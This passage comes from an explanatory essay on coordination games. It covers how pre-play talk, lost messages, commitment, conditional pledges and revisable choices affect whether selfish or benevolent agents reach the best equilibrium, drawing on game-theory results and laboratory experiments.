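Talk has better prospects in games with two actions. Heller describes earlier work by Karl Schlag and by Abhijit Banerjee and Jörgen Weibull, who found that only outcomes close to the best are stable when there are many messages. In Whiff and Poof's game, for example, each agent might send one of k messages at random, then push if the two messages differ and not push if they match. This pattern is stable and is worth 10 − 4/k on average, which is 9 with four messages and 9.96 with a hundred.

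| Source | Added assumption | Result when payoffs are shared |
|---|---|---|
| Farrell and Rabin | Everyone knows that listeners believe self-committing, self-signalling messages | A speaker can make sure of the best equilibrium in a simple coordination game |
| Rabin | Players talk for a long time and reach an equilibrium | They reach the best one |
| Lo | Listeners never invert a message, and players avoid weakly dominated strategies | Whiff and Poof get 10 |
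| Schlag and Vida | Listeners believe any statement from a credible language | Two players with two actions each reach the best equilibrium, but may not with three |
| *Efficiency in evolutionary games* | Successful behaviour spreads, and newcomers have an unused signal | Worse equilibria don't last |
| Demichelis and Weibull | Agents tell the truth when lying gains them nothing | Only the best outcome is stable, but a small ordinary cost of lying may not be enough |

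Assumptions about how listeners treat words can help two strangers who meet only once, but they presuppose the listener's trust. The evolutionary models are meant to explain where that trust comes from, but they apply to populations whose members meet many times, so they offer little help to a pair of agents who have just one chance to push.

### Two generals and a lost messenger

The discussion so far has assumed that every message arrives. Computer scientists use the coordinated attack problem to study what happens when messages can be lost. Two generals are camped on opposite sides of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will be heavily defeated. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger.

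The first general sends the message "Attack at dawn" but can't tell whether it has arrived. If it does, the second general can send a confirmation, but then can't tell whether that has arrived. If the first general acknowledges the confirmation, the first general is again unsure whether the latest message got through. However many messages arrive, the plan never becomes common knowledge.

No set of instructions can make the generals attack together based on their messages and also guarantee that neither ever attacks alone. Suppose such instructions exist. Of the cases in which the generals attack, take the one where the fewest messages arrive, and imagine that the last of these is lost, along with any sent later. Its sender can't tell that it was lost and still attacks. Since neither general ever attacks alone, the other must attack too. The generals would then attack after one message fewer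 than the minimum, which is a contradiction. This can be avoided only if they attack even when no messages arrive, and in that case they didn't need to talk.

This proof applies to benevolent generals as well as selfish ones, because it concerns what they can know, not what they want. But it assumes that their plan must guarantee that no general ever attacks alone. Generals who want the best result on average might accept a small risk of that happening.

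### Rubinstein's electronic mail game

In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein published the electronic mail game, in which the players can weigh such risks. We can describe it with the same two generals. On most days the enemy is ready and both generals should hold back, but on some days it is off guard and both should attack. Each general gets 10 if they both make the right choice for the day, and 0 if they both make the wrong one. If only one attacks, that general loses 20 and the other gets 0.

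Only the first general can see whether the enemy is off guard. If so, the first general's computer automatically sends a message to the second general's computer, which confirms it. The first computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message goes missing. Each message has a 1 per cent chance of going missing, and each general can see how many messages their own computer has sent.

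On a day when the enemy is off guard, the computers send about 100 messages on average. Both generals almost always know that they should attack. Yet if they are selfish and the first general holds back when the enemy is ready, the only equilibrium is one in which they never attack.

1. When the enemy is ready, the first general holds back.
2. If the second general receives nothing, the enemy is probably ready, since a message rarely goes missing. The second general therefore holds back.
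3. Suppose the first general's computer has sent one message and received no reply. There was a 1 per cent chance that the message would go missing, and a 0.99 per cent chance that it would arrive but the reply would go missing. It is therefore slightly more likely than not that the second general received nothing and will hold back. Attacking is worth at most −5.1 on average and holding back is worth at least 0, so the first general holds back.
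4. Suppose the second general's computer has sent one reply and heard nothing more. It is slightly more likely than not that the reply went missing, and in that case the first general holds back, by step 3. The second general therefore holds back too.
5. The same reasoning applies after two messages, three messages and so on without end.

A more reliable network wouldn't help these generals. When a computer stops receiving replies, the network has lost either that computer's last message or the reply to it. The chance that it lost the computer's message is always slightly above one half, however rarely messages are lost.

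### When the generals share the loss

Steps 3 and 4 depend on who suffers when only one general attacks. A selfish general who holds back gets 0 even if the other attacks alone and loses 20. Benevolent generals count that loss no matter who suffers it, so holding back is no longer the safe choice.

Let M be the total value when both generals make the right choice, and let L be the total loss when only one attacks. If they both make the wrong choice, the outcome is worth 0. In the example, M and L are both 20. Suppose each general attacks once they know that the enemy is off guard. The first general then attacks whenever the enemy is off guard, and the second attacks after receiving at least one message.

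The first general has most reason to doubt this rule after sending one message and receiving no reply. If each message goes missing with probability ε, the first message goes missing with probability ε, and the reply goes missing with probability (1 − ε)ε. Dividing both by ε gives relative weights of 1 for the second general having received nothing and 1 − ε for the second general being about to attack. Attacking is at least as good as holding back if

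(1 − ε)M − L ≥ −(1 − ε)L,

which we can rearrange as (1 − ε)(M + L) ≥ L, or

ε ≤ M/(M + L).

The rule also gives the right choice in every other case. If the enemy is ready, the second general has received nothing and will hold back, so the first should hold back too. A second general who receives nothing should hold back, because a ready enemy is more likely than a lost message. In the remaining cases, each general knows that the other will attack, so attacking is best. The rule is therefore an equilibrium whenever ε is at or below this limit.

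When M and L both equal 20, a lone attack is as bad as a joint success is good, and benevolent generals can follow the rule even if half of all messages are lost. If a lone attack were 99 times as bad, they could follow it only if no more than 1 per cent of messages were lost.

Comparing the rule with never attacking gives the same limit. When the enemy is off guard, the rule is worth (1 − ε)M − εL on average and never attacking is worth 0, so the rule is better when ε is below M/(M + L). At a loss rate of 1 per cent, the rule is worth 19.6.

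The confirmations don't contribute to this result. If the first general waited for a reply before attacking, the average value would fall to 19.4, because the second general would attack alone whenever the reply got lost. Sending several copies of the first message would be more useful. Even if each copy had a 1 in 10 chance of getting lost, three independent copies would all get lost only 1 time in 1,000.

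The generals don't have to be fully benevolent either. With these payoffs and an altruism weight of w, they can follow the rule if the loss rate ε is at most 1 − 20/(10 + 30w). This limit is positive when w is above 1/3, and it is 20 per cent when w is 1/2.

Benevolence therefore removes Rubinstein's paradox but not the worse equilibrium. If each general expects the other to hold back however many messages arrive, both will hold back, because a general who attacked would attack alone. A perfectly reliable network wouldn't change this, since the generals could still ignore its messages, as Poof ignored Whiff.

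Agents can also be unsure which messages the other can use. Blume (2018), in *Failure of common knowledge of language in common-interest communication games*, studies this when preferences are perfectly aligned. Even if both agents know there are enough messages to convey everything that matters, there may be no equilibrium that achieves the best result, because they are unsure what the other knows about the available messages. Such an equilibrium does exist when the number of messages is large enough relative to this uncertainty.

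## What happens in experiments when players can talk first?

Participants in experiments already share a language, and most are used to believing what others say. Experimenters can have them play the same game with and without messages and count how often they reach the better equilibrium.

The most pessimistic results without talk come from the minimum-effort game, which Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil studied in 1990. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, describes it as a model of a team whose least hard-working member holds everyone back. Each player chooses an effort from 1 to 7 and earns, in dollars,

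0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

Each player earns $1.30 if everyone chooses 7 and $0.70 if everyone chooses 1. A player who chooses 7 while someone else chooses 1 earns only $0.10. The game has seven equilibria without randomising, one for each effort level that everyone could share. No player gains by leaving one of these alone, because each step up costs 10 cents and earns nothing, while each step down saves 10 cents but loses 20.

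Students played in groups of 14 to 16. They could not talk, and after each round they learned only the lowest effort anyone in the group had chosen. Their first choices varied widely, but within ten rounds 72 per cent were choosing the lowest effort. The experimenters then made effort free, and 84 per cent immediately chose 7, the highest level, so the students evidently understood the game. When effort became costly again, 84 per cent were choosing the lowest effort within five rounds. But when students from these groups played in fixed pairs, 90 per cent were choosing the highest effort within seven rounds.

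Group size matters because one person's low effort can reduce everyone's payoff. A selfish player should add a unit of effort only if there is more than an even chance that everyone else will match it. In a group of 15 whose members decide independently, each of the others must be at least 95 per cent likely to do so. A benevolent player would weigh the 10 cent cost against the 20 cents that each of the 15 members could gain, or $3 in all. A 1 in 30 chance would then be enough, which requires each of the others to be about 78 per cent likely to match. Benevolence makes the best equilibrium easier to reach, but the players would still need considerable confidence in one another to aim for it.

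### One message or two?

In *Communication in Coordination Games*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992) studied communication between two players. In one of their games, a player who chooses the safe option gets 800 points whatever the other does. If both take a risk, each gets 1,000, but a player who takes it alone gets nothing. A selfish player should therefore take the risk only if the other is more than 80 per cent likely to take it too.

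*Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) gives results for the last 11 of the 22 rounds. Without messages, no pairs reached the better equilibrium. When one player could announce a plan, 53 per cent of pairs reached it, and when both could, 90 per cent did.

A single message worked only about half the time, even though a player who plays safe in this game has no motive to mislead. A sender who announces the risky action still has to guess whether the receiver will follow. In the first 11 rounds, according to Charness, receivers did so 82 per cent of the time. A sender who took the risk could therefore expect about 820 points, barely more than the 800 guaranteed by playing safe. When both players speak, each also hears what the other intends.

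In another type of game, which included an additional cooperative action, Cooper and colleagues found that one-way messages led players to play the better equilibrium more often, but two-way messages did not always reduce coordination failures.

### Two tests of Aumann's argument

Aumann's objection to talk applies when a player who plays safe wants the other to take the risk. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, introduced this motive by changing the payoffs for playing safe. In their Aumann-type game, a player who plays safe gets 900 if the other takes the risk and 700 if the other also plays safe. The other payoffs match those in Cooper's game, which they also ran for comparison.

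The main experiment involved 160 people in Manchester, in eight sessions of 20. Each person played ten rounds at a computer, with a different partner every time. In half the sessions, both players first completed the sentence "I intend to choose", knowing they did not have to keep to it. The table gives the share of pairs that reached each outcome. The last row gives the average payoff, calculated from those shares.

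| | Cooper's game, no messages | Cooper's game, messages | Aumann-type game, no messages | Aumann-type game, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both take the risk | 2% | 70% | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Both play safe | 68% | 16.5% | 67.5% | 34.5% |
| Only one takes the risk | 30% | 13.5% | 27% | 47% |
| Average payoff per player | 684 | 886 | 649 | 638 |

Players in the Aumann-type game announced the risky action about as often as players in Cooper's game, but they kept their word much less often. They announced it 81 per cent of the time and chose it only 42 per cent of the time. When both players in a pair had announced it, both chose it in 32 of 130 cases, compared with 137 of 148 in Cooper's game. Talk tripled the share of pairs in the better equilibrium, but it also led more people to take the risk alone, so the average payoff fell slightly.

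Charness got much better results with one-way messages. Students in Barcelona played ten rounds with randomly chosen partners. In each pair, one player wrote their intended action on a slip of paper, and the other read it before acting. Each got 90 if both took the risk and 70 if both played safe. If only one took the risk, that player got 50, 10 or 0, depending on the version of the game, and the other got 80. The version with a payoff of 0 is Aumann's table with every payoff multiplied by ten.

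Senders announced the risky action 95 per cent of the time, and 94 per cent of those who announced it then chose it. Both players chose the risky action in 86 per cent of pairs with messages, compared with 13 to 21 per cent without them, depending on the version. Without messages, the better equilibrium became rarer as the rounds went on, but with messages there was little change.

To check whether the students felt bound by what they had written, Charness used the same slips in a prisoner's dilemma. Of the 90 messages, 71 promised cooperation, but only seven of those senders kept the promise, and only six receivers cooperated after reading such a promise. A written message was not enough to make most people act against a clear incentive.

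The payoffs don't explain why talk worked so well in Barcelona and so badly in Manchester. Charness also ran the Manchester game with one-way written messages, and both players took the risk in 84 per cent of pairs. The remaining possible explanations are the number of speakers, the use of paper instead of computers, and differences between the students. Charness suggests that two simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret when each player has a motive to mislead, but reaches no firm conclusion.

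### Acting first and speaking afterwards

In Schlag and Vida's theory, talk helps selfish players in Aumann's game only if it is about plans, not past actions. Joseph Farrell had earlier suggested that Aumann's argument is compelling when the speaker chooses an action before a message, and less clear when the message comes first. Charness tested this in the version of the game where a player who takes the risk alone gets 10, by having senders record their action before they filled in the message slip.

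Both players took the risk in 38 per cent of pairs, compared with 88 per cent in the same version when the message came first and 13 per cent when there was no message. Results differed widely between the six groups of six players. In two groups nearly everyone took the risk, two others soon settled on playing safe, and two were still mixed after ten rounds. With so few groups, a conservative statistical test can detect a difference between the reversed order and the usual one, but not between the reversed order and no messages.

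In the reversed order, senders had already chosen when they sent their messages, so their lies can also be identified. Of the 95 senders who had played safe, 63 claimed to have taken the risk. If the receiver believed this and took the risk, the sender gained 10 points and the receiver lost 60. Anyone who gave the receiver's payoff more than one-sixth the weight of their own would have told the truth, so most of these senders did not behave benevolently.

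Because some senders lied, their announcements were only weakly informative. Of the senders who said they had taken the risk, 57 per cent really had. A selfish receiver needed to be about 86 per cent confident that the sender had taken the risk before taking it too, so playing safe was the better reply. A benevolent receiver would have needed to be only 36 per cent confident, and so should have taken the risk even with these senders.

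### Do the results follow the altruism weight?

In each of these games, the message becomes self-signalling above some threshold altruism weight. If the motive to mislead mattered most, talk should work best in the games with the lowest threshold, because the largest share of people would exceed it and have no reason to lie.

| Game | Weight above which the message is self-signalling | Who speaks | Both take the risk without messages | Both take the risk with messages |
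|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | 0 | One / both | 0% | 53% / 90% |
| Same payoffs, run by Clark and colleagues | 0 | Both | 2% | 70% |
| Same payoffs, run by Charness | 0 | One | Not tested | 72% |
| Clark and colleagues, Aumann-type | 2/7 | Both | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Same payoffs, run by Charness | 2/7 | One | Not tested | 84% |
| Charness, lone risk-taker gets 50 | 1/2 | One | 21% | 84% |
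| Charness, lone risk-taker gets 10 | 1/6 | One | 13% | 88% |
| Charness, lone risk-taker gets 0 | 1/7 | One | 17% | 86% |

The results follow this pattern when both players speak, but not when only one does. Charness's three versions gave nearly the same result although their weights range from 1/7 to 1/2. Of Charness's five games, the one with Cooper's payoffs, which give no motive to mislead, had the lowest rate of risky play. The main reason is that more senders announced the safe action, which paid 800 whatever the receiver did. When senders announced the risky action, both players took it 86 per cent of the time.

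Clark and colleagues then tried a third game, in which even a selfish player has a reason to be honest. Each player gets 1,000 if both take the risk and 900 if both play safe. If only one takes the risk, that player gets nothing and the other gets 700, so a player who plays safe wants the other to do the same. In a single session with messages, players announced the risky action only 48.5 per cent of the time and mostly ended up in the worse equilibrium. They usually kept their agreements, but many of these were agreements to play safe, so credible messages helped them settle on the outcome worth 900.

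Those announcements made sense for selfish players, because the better equilibrium was worth only 100 points more. From the choices they observed, Clark and colleagues estimated that a player who announced the risky action and then made the best reply could expect about 856 points, compared with 880 for announcing the safe one.

The same calculation gives the opposite result for the total payoff. A benevolent player facing the same partners could expect a total of about 1,725 after announcing the risky action and 1,691 after announcing the safe one. The selfish subjects' failure in this game is therefore weak evidence that benevolent agents would fail too.

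The effect of honesty is also hard to separate from the effect of risk, because payoffs that remove the motive to mislead often make the better equilibrium less risky too. *Coordination in games with incomplete information* (McDaniel, 2011) compared two stag hunts in which only one player knew for certain that the game was not a prisoner's dilemma. The informed player could benefit from talk in only one of them. In that game, messages about the better action were self-signalling when the stag hunt was being played, but a selfish player also needed only 40 per cent confidence to choose that action, compared with 67 per cent in the other game. Either difference could explain the result.

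### Talk in groups of nine

Blume and Ortmann (2007), in *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, added messages to the minimum-effort game. They used the same payoffs as Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil but only nine players per group. Before each of eight rounds, every player sent a number from 1 to 7 to indicate the effort they planned, and the computer showed how many people had sent each number.

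Most players ended up choosing the highest effort in six of the eight groups with messages, but in none of the four groups without them. This is a generous measure of success, since a single low choice among nine is enough to reduce everyone's pay. Each player would have earned $10.40 if everyone had always chosen the highest effort, 7, and $5.60 if everyone had always chosen the lowest, 1. Players in groups with messages averaged about $7.60. Those in groups without messages averaged $4.44, less than if they had all chosen 1 from the start.

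Two groups failed even though their players could talk. Effort fell to the lowest level in one and stayed around 4 or 5 in the other. The lowest-earning group with messages averaged $3.90, less than any group without messages.

About 80 per cent of players chose 7 in the first round, with or without messages. But in three of the four groups without messages, one player chose 1, and effort soon fell. Most groups with messages kept their effort high. Blume and Ortmann suggest that players used repeated messages to negotiate. Half of the players changed their message at least once.

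Even when each promise is fairly reliable, someone in a large group is likely to break theirs. In the first round, 86 per cent of players who announced 7 went on to choose it. If eight players each keep such a promise with that probability, independently of each other, the chance that all eight do is only about 30 per cent. A selfish ninth player should move from 6 to 7 only if that chance is above one half. A benevolent player would count everyone's gain and need only a 1 in 18 chance, so promises this reliable would be enough.

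Players have little motive to exaggerate in this game. A selfish player who plans an effort of 4 neither gains nor loses by persuading the others to choose 7. The others would each waste 30 cents, so a speaker who cares about them at all has a reason to be honest if they are likely to follow what the speaker announces. In the failing groups, some players announced 7 and then chose less, but others announced a low effort and kept to it. Blume and Ortmann suggest that the honest players may have wanted to avoid harming the others.

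In a second game, payoffs depended on the group's median effort, so one low choice could not reduce everyone's payoff. Most players in seven of the eight groups with messages ended up choosing the highest effort, 7, compared with two of the eight groups without messages. In this game, messages helped from the first round, raising the share of players who chose 7 from 29 to 54 per cent.

How many people speak may also matter. Charness describes an experiment by Weber and colleagues on the minimum-effort game in which coordination improved as a larger share of the group spoke at once.

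### What paid subjects can show about benevolent agents

All these experimenters paid subjects for their own points. Some subjects may have cared about their partners anyway, but most of those who played safe and lied about it can't have cared much. To apply the results to benevolent agents, we have to ask how each game would change if the players valued their combined points.

Benevolent players need less confidence that others will take the risk. In the two-player games of Cooper, Clark and Charness, a selfish player should take the risk only if the other is at least 67 to 88 per cent likely to take it, depending on the game. For a fully benevolent player, the threshold is 17 to 46 per cent. Benevolent players would also have no motive to mislead a single listener about their plans. The successes in Barcelona are therefore encouraging, since talk worked there despite the higher threshold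 and the motive to mislead. The failures in Manchester are less informative about benevolent agents, because they may have depended on that motive.

But students who read "I intend to take the risk" know what the words mean and have a lifetime's experience of people who usually do what they say. Benevolence doesn't supply that knowledge or experience. The experiments show that such experience is often enough to support cooperation between strangers. They can't show whether benevolent agents without it would come to trust each other, which is what Hodgson and Lewis disagreed about.

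Experimenters could test benevolent agents more directly by paying each player the group's total earnings. Messages could add little in Hi-Lo, where people already do well without talking. A minimum-effort game with 15 players and pooled pay would be a harder test, because a player would still need to be about 78 per cent confident that each of the others would choose high effort.

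## How does commitment rule out the worse equilibrium?

In a group of 15 with pooled pay, a player would have to trust promises that the 14 others could still break. Players would need less trust if some of them could put in their effort first, publicly and irreversibly. Unlike a non-binding message, such a commitment changes the game the others face.

### Moving first

Suppose Whiff moves first, either taping the button down or locking it so that it can't be pushed, and Poof sees which before choosing. We can predict their choices by backward induction, which means starting with the last choice and working back. If Whiff has taped the button down, pushing yields 10 and not pushing yields 0, so Poof pushes. If Whiff has locked it, pushing yields 0 and not pushing yields 6, so Poof doesn't push. Whiff is therefore choosing between 10 and 6, and tapes the button down.

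This game still has a Nash equilibrium worth 6, in which Poof plans never to push and Whiff therefore locks the button. But Poof would abandon that plan on seeing the tape, because not pushing would then yield 0 instead of 10. Game theorists call an equilibrium subgame perfect if every agent would still want to follow its plan at any point the game could reach. The only subgame-perfect outcome in this game is worth 10.

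When Whiff moves first, the players also avoid the circular predictions that make Hi-Lo puzzling. Poof no longer has to predict anything, and Whiff only has to know that Poof will see the tape and pick the better of two outcomes.

The same reasoning works in every common-payoff game where agents move one at a time and see all the earlier moves. The last agent picks the best outcome still available. The agent before it knows this and keeps the best outcome within reach, and so on back to the first. Moving in turn also solves the two-door problem, since the second agent takes the door the first one didn't.

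The commitment has to be visible and hard to undo. Suppose Poof will push only after seeing the tape, and sees it with probability v. Taping is then worth 10v on average, against 6 for leaving the button alone, so Whiff should tape the button only if v is above 60 per cent. If Whiff could quietly peel the tape off again, taping would be no more binding than a message.

### When only some of the group commit

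If the ten agents decide in turn whether to join the project, backward induction leads all of them to join. Ruling out the worse equilibrium is harder if a few commit and the rest then choose at the same time.

Suppose three agents have permanently joined. Each of the other seven then needs only the remaining six to join. Even if each of those six has a 50% chance of joining, the expected value of joining is 100 × (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6, compared with 1 for staying out, so all seven should join. Two early joiners would not be enough, because the expected value of joining at the same odds would be only about 0.8. The first three together risk 3 units for the chance to raise the total from 10 to 100.

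But these early commitments only make the worse equilibrium less attractive. If each of the seven is convinced that the others will stay out, each will stay out too, and the total will be 7. This can happen as long as at least two agents are undecided.

Jin, Zhou and Brandenburger (2023) prove in *Coordination via delay* that early commitment can rule out the worse equilibrium when a project needs everyone to join. In their model, players can join for good at an early stage or wait, and those who waited then make a final choice. Two players always reach the best outcome. With three or more, the project may still fail because each player waits and plans to join only if all the others joined early, so nobody joins.

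More stages would solve the problem for benevolent agents. If nine of the ten agents have joined, the last one joins too. If two are still out with two stages left, either can join now and count on the other to follow. By the same reasoning, ten agents with ten stages are sure to reach 100, because any of them can join at the first stage knowing that the rest will follow. With fewer stages than agents, staying out is still an equilibrium.

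Jin and colleagues propose a quicker method that makes the safe choice binding instead. Each player can either permanently opt out early or wait. Those who wait learn whether anyone has opted out, and then decide whether to join. For the ten benevolent agents, the argument has three steps.

1. Once someone has opted out, the project can't succeed, so nobody should join.
2. An agent who intends to stay out whatever happens should opt out early. The agent produces 1 unit either way, but opting out early warns the others not to waste their effort.
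3. An agent who waits must therefore intend to join if nobody opts out. Waiting with that intention is never worse than opting out, and it gives 100 instead of 10 if everyone does it.

Like Lo's argument about messages, this one assumes that players avoid weakly dominated strategies. Subgame perfection alone would still allow everyone to wait and then stay out. The second step also requires players to care about each other enough to help when they lose nothing by it, which benevolent agents do.

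Jin and colleagues tested these arrangements on students in Shanghai, who played 15 rounds in fixed groups of four. Each player got 55 points if all four took a risk and 45 for playing safe, but only 5 for taking the risk when another player didn't. Groups reached the best outcome 14 per cent of the time when they had to choose at once, and more than 60 per cent of the time when they could wait and only the safe choice was binding. Making only the risky choice binding did not significantly improve on choosing at once. The most common strategy in that version was to wait and take the risk only if all the others already had, and if all four players do this, nobody takes the risk.

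When first choices were non-binding, the results fell in between. Average pay rose significantly, but about a dozen groups were too few to establish an effect on how often groups reached the best outcome. The advantage of waiting was also much smaller among players who changed groups every round. They reached the best outcome more often than players without the option to wait, but did not earn significantly more.

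### Pledges that bind only if enough people sign

An agent who joins early takes a risk on behalf of the group, and a conditional pledge removes that risk. *Commitment Mechanisms*, a page on the online forum LessWrong, describes one such pledge, the assurance contract, as a commitment that depends on others also committing.

Suppose each of the ten agents can sign a pledge to join the project, and the pledge takes effect only if all ten sign. Otherwise, everyone works alone. The table shows the total.

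| | All nine others sign | At least one other doesn't sign |
|---|---|---|
| Agent signs | 100 | 10 |
| Agent doesn't sign | 10 | 10 |

Signing is never worse than not signing, and it is better if everyone else signs. So even a one in a million chance that all nine others will sign is enough reason to sign, while joining outright makes sense only if there is more than a 1 in 100 chance that all nine others will join.

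Nobody signing is still an equilibrium, because one signature makes no difference when at least two others are missing. But no agent risks anything by signing, so this equilibrium holds only if each is certain that the pledge will fail, or doesn't bother to sign even though signing takes no effort.

The pledge gives this protection only if it is binding. If signatures were merely statements of intent, all ten agents could sign and then stay out because each suspected that someone else would stay out.

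The number of signatures required also matters. If the project needs ten people but the pledge takes effect at eight, eight signers could be committed to a project that fails. Requiring too many signatures lets any one agent block the pledge. Suppose the project needs only nine people, and each of the ten agents has a 5 per cent chance of never seeing the pledge. The pledge would take effect 60 per cent of the time if it required all ten signatures, and 91 per cent if it required nine.

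Conditional pledges suit Regan's example of a society under a dictator, where a revolt succeeds if 500 people take part. A pledge to revolt once 500 have signed would keep the signers from revolting in too small a group. But signing is risk-free only if a failed pledge doesn't harm the signers, and here the police might find the list before it has 500 names.

*Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments* (2020) reports that suitable commitment deals significantly improve coordination and welfare in models of populations whose members copy successful behaviour.

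### Revising a choice before a deadline

Agents can get much of the benefit of commitment without anyone giving up an option at the start. Suppose Whiff and Poof each have a switch, visible to both, that can be set to push or not push. Only the settings at midnight count. Each can change their own switch only at random moments, which come once an hour on average and never at the same time for both.

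Kamada and Kandori (2020) study games with this structure in *Revision Games*. Some stock exchanges use a similar procedure before they open. Traders can post orders that everyone sees and withdraw them until trading starts. Orders count only if they are still posted at the opening.

Calcagno, Kamada and colleagues (2014), in *Asynchronicity and coordination in common and opposing interest games*, prove that two players in this position will almost certainly reach the best outcome if they have enough time and both strictly prefer that outcome to all the others. More precisely, for any probability below 1, there is a period long enough that every subgame-perfect equilibrium leads to the best outcome with at least that probability, whatever the initial settings.

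The first step shows that once both switches are set to push, neither agent will change theirs. This is clear just before midnight, because an agent who switched away would probably have no time to switch back. Now suppose it holds from some moment onwards, and an agent gets a chance to switch slightly earlier. Leaving the switch alone leads to 10 unless a switch changes before that moment, and we can make the chance of this as small as we like by shortening the interval. Switching away carries a definite risk of never getting another chance, which would lose at least 4. The agent therefore leaves the switch alone. We can extend this argument backwards from midnight to any earlier time.

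The same reasoning shows that if Whiff's switch is set to push, Poof will set the other switch to push at the next chance. The second step is that Whiff can therefore set the switch to push at the first opportunity, leave it there and wait for Poof to follow. This fails only if time runs out before both have had a chance, Whiff first and then Poof. With T hours to go, the probability of that is e^(−T)(1 + T), or about 4 per cent for five hours and 0.05 per cent for ten. Whiff can therefore guarantee an average of at least 9.6 with five hours left and more than 9.99 with ten. No equilibrium can give less than Whiff can guarantee, so staying at 6 is no longer an equilibrium.

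The result holds even when the better action is risky. In one example from Calcagno and colleagues, each player gets 2 if both take the risk, 1 for playing safe and −10 for taking the risk alone. If they chose only once and at the same time, each would need to be more than 92 per cent confident that the other would take the risk before taking it too. With enough time to revise their choices, both almost always end up taking the risk, because a player who moves first can expect the other to follow long before the deadline.

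If Poof couldn't see Whiff's switch, Whiff's setting couldn't influence Poof's, and the agents would be back in the original game. If they could see the settings but always changed them at the same moment, each would have to guess what the other was about to do, and both could keep choosing not to push. Calcagno and colleagues prove that worse equilibria remain when nearly all the chances to revise are simultaneous, so a little staggering isn't enough to prevent this.

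Whiff's setting matters more than an announcement because there is always some chance that Whiff won't be able to change it before midnight. This makes the setting a small commitment, which grows as midnight approaches.

### Larger groups

The first step of the proof works for any number of agents, but the second doesn't. If all ten agents are set to stay out of the project and one switches to joining, eight more must switch before the last one is sure to follow.

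Calcagno and colleagues show that a group will still reach the best outcome, given enough time, if its members' interests are similar enough. Let K measure how far their interests diverge, with K = 1 when their payoffs are identical. Let α and β be the shares of all the chances to revise that go to the two agents who get the fewest. The condition is

(1 − α − β)K < 1 − β.

When K is 1, this only requires α to be above zero, so it always holds for benevolent agents.

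An example with three players shows what can go wrong otherwise. Each chooses a or b. If all choose a, each gets 1. If exactly two choose b, those two get 0 and the third gets −1. In every other case, everyone gets −1. Suppose two players are set to a and one to b. The best outcome is one change away, but each player set to a has a reason to switch to b before the other does, because the first to switch makes sure of getting 0 and leaves the other with −1.

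Benevolent players have no such reason. They would compare the totals, which are 3 if all choose a and −1 if two choose b, so the two players set to a would wait for the third. In a common-payoff game, nobody can protect their own interests at someone else's expense, so an agent who has moved towards the best outcome needn't worry that another will abandon it for private gain.

### Testing talk against commitment

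In *Perfect and imperfect real-time monitoring in a minimum-effort game*, Deck and Nikiforakis (2012) had groups of six play ten rounds of the minimum-effort game. In each round, players had 60 seconds to set their effort from 1 to 7, and only the final settings counted. During that time, some players saw everyone's current setting, some saw only those of their two neighbours in a circle, and some saw none. All players learned everyone's final choice after each round.

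| What players could see during the round | Groups that reached the best equilibrium | Average lowest effort, last five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's setting | 8 of 10 | 5.7 |
| Two neighbours' settings | 4 of 10 | 4.0 |
| No settings | 5 of 10 | 3.3 |

Players who saw only their neighbours' settings didn't do significantly better than players who saw nobody's. Deck and Nikiforakis suggest that players couldn't tell whether a neighbour with a high setting was responding to high effort further round the circle or trying to encourage it.

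These settings were closer to talk than to commitment, because players could change them until the last second. In both groups that failed despite seeing everything, one player seems to have caused the failure by lowering their effort just before time ran out. In a revision game, a player who planned to do this might not get the chance.

Continuous talk can still be better than a single message. *The effect of continuous-time cheap talk in the experimental minimum effort game* reports that players chose higher effort when they could keep changing their messages and watch everyone else's than when each sent only one message.

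Deck and Nikiforakis also describe a 1992 experiment by Dorsey on contributions to a shared fund. Some players could only raise their contributions over time, while others could also lower them. Watching each other's contributions significantly increased cooperation only when players couldn't take them back and the project needed a minimum total to go ahead. The players in this experiment had a selfish reason to withdraw their contributions at the last moment, which benevolent agents would not have.

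*Bidding with money or action plans* (Sherstyuk, Karmanskaya and Teslia, 2016) compared binding and revisable proposals. Its motivating example was Russia's 2012 allocation of mobile phone licences, in which companies competed by promising to invest. In each session, eight people proposed an effort from 1 to 7, and the four with the highest proposals won places in a minimum-effort game. The others earned nothing. In some sessions the winners had to carry out their proposals, and in others they could revise them after learning the lowest winning proposal.

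When proposals were binding, the average lowest effort was 6.97 out of 7, and players earned almost the maximum possible. When players could revise their proposals, the average lowest effort was 5.33, and they earned 79 per cent of the maximum. With only five groups of each kind, this difference was not statistically significant. Groups that played without competing for places had an average lowest effort of 2.79.

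In the revisable sessions, every player proposed 7 in every round, because a high proposal helped to win a place and carried no penalty. Players could therefore learn little from the proposals about what the others planned to do. Two of the five groups then chose 7 straight away, and the other three chose lower and less steady efforts.

However, binding proposals succeeded only because players competed selfishly. If all eight people propose 1, each has an even chance of a place worth 70 points. Someone who proposes 2 is sure of a place, so they gain 35 points on average and lose only 10 through extra effort. Players therefore outbid each other until they all reach 7. Eight benevolent people wouldn't do this, because they wouldn't care who got the places. If one of them raised a proposal from 1 to 2, the lowest effort would stay at 1 and their total points would fall by 10, so they could all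 remain at 1.

*A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment* (Avoyan and Ramos, 2023) avoids this complication because its players don't have to compete for places. Before playing a minimum-effort game, they communicate and gradually become committed to what they have said. Jin and colleagues describe an earlier version of the study as using random chances to revise, much like those of Whiff and Poof. Avoyan and Ramos show that, in theory, only the best equilibrium remains. In their experiment, this arrangement significantly increased earnings and led to more efficient results than several forms of non-binding communication. This is the clearest evidence that commitment adds something to talk, although the subjects were again ordinary people and not fully benevolent ones.

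Groups can also build up to a large commitment in small steps. In *One Step at a Time* (2020), each player decided whether to contribute a fixed stake, and everyone got back twice the stake if all contributed and nothing otherwise. Some groups faced a high stake from the start, some jumped from a low stake to a high one, and others moved up gradually. The groups that moved up gradually coordinated best at the high stake. Although nothing bound the players to continue, each success at a lower stake gave them evidence that the others would contribute, before they had much to lose.

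### Swearing to tell the truth

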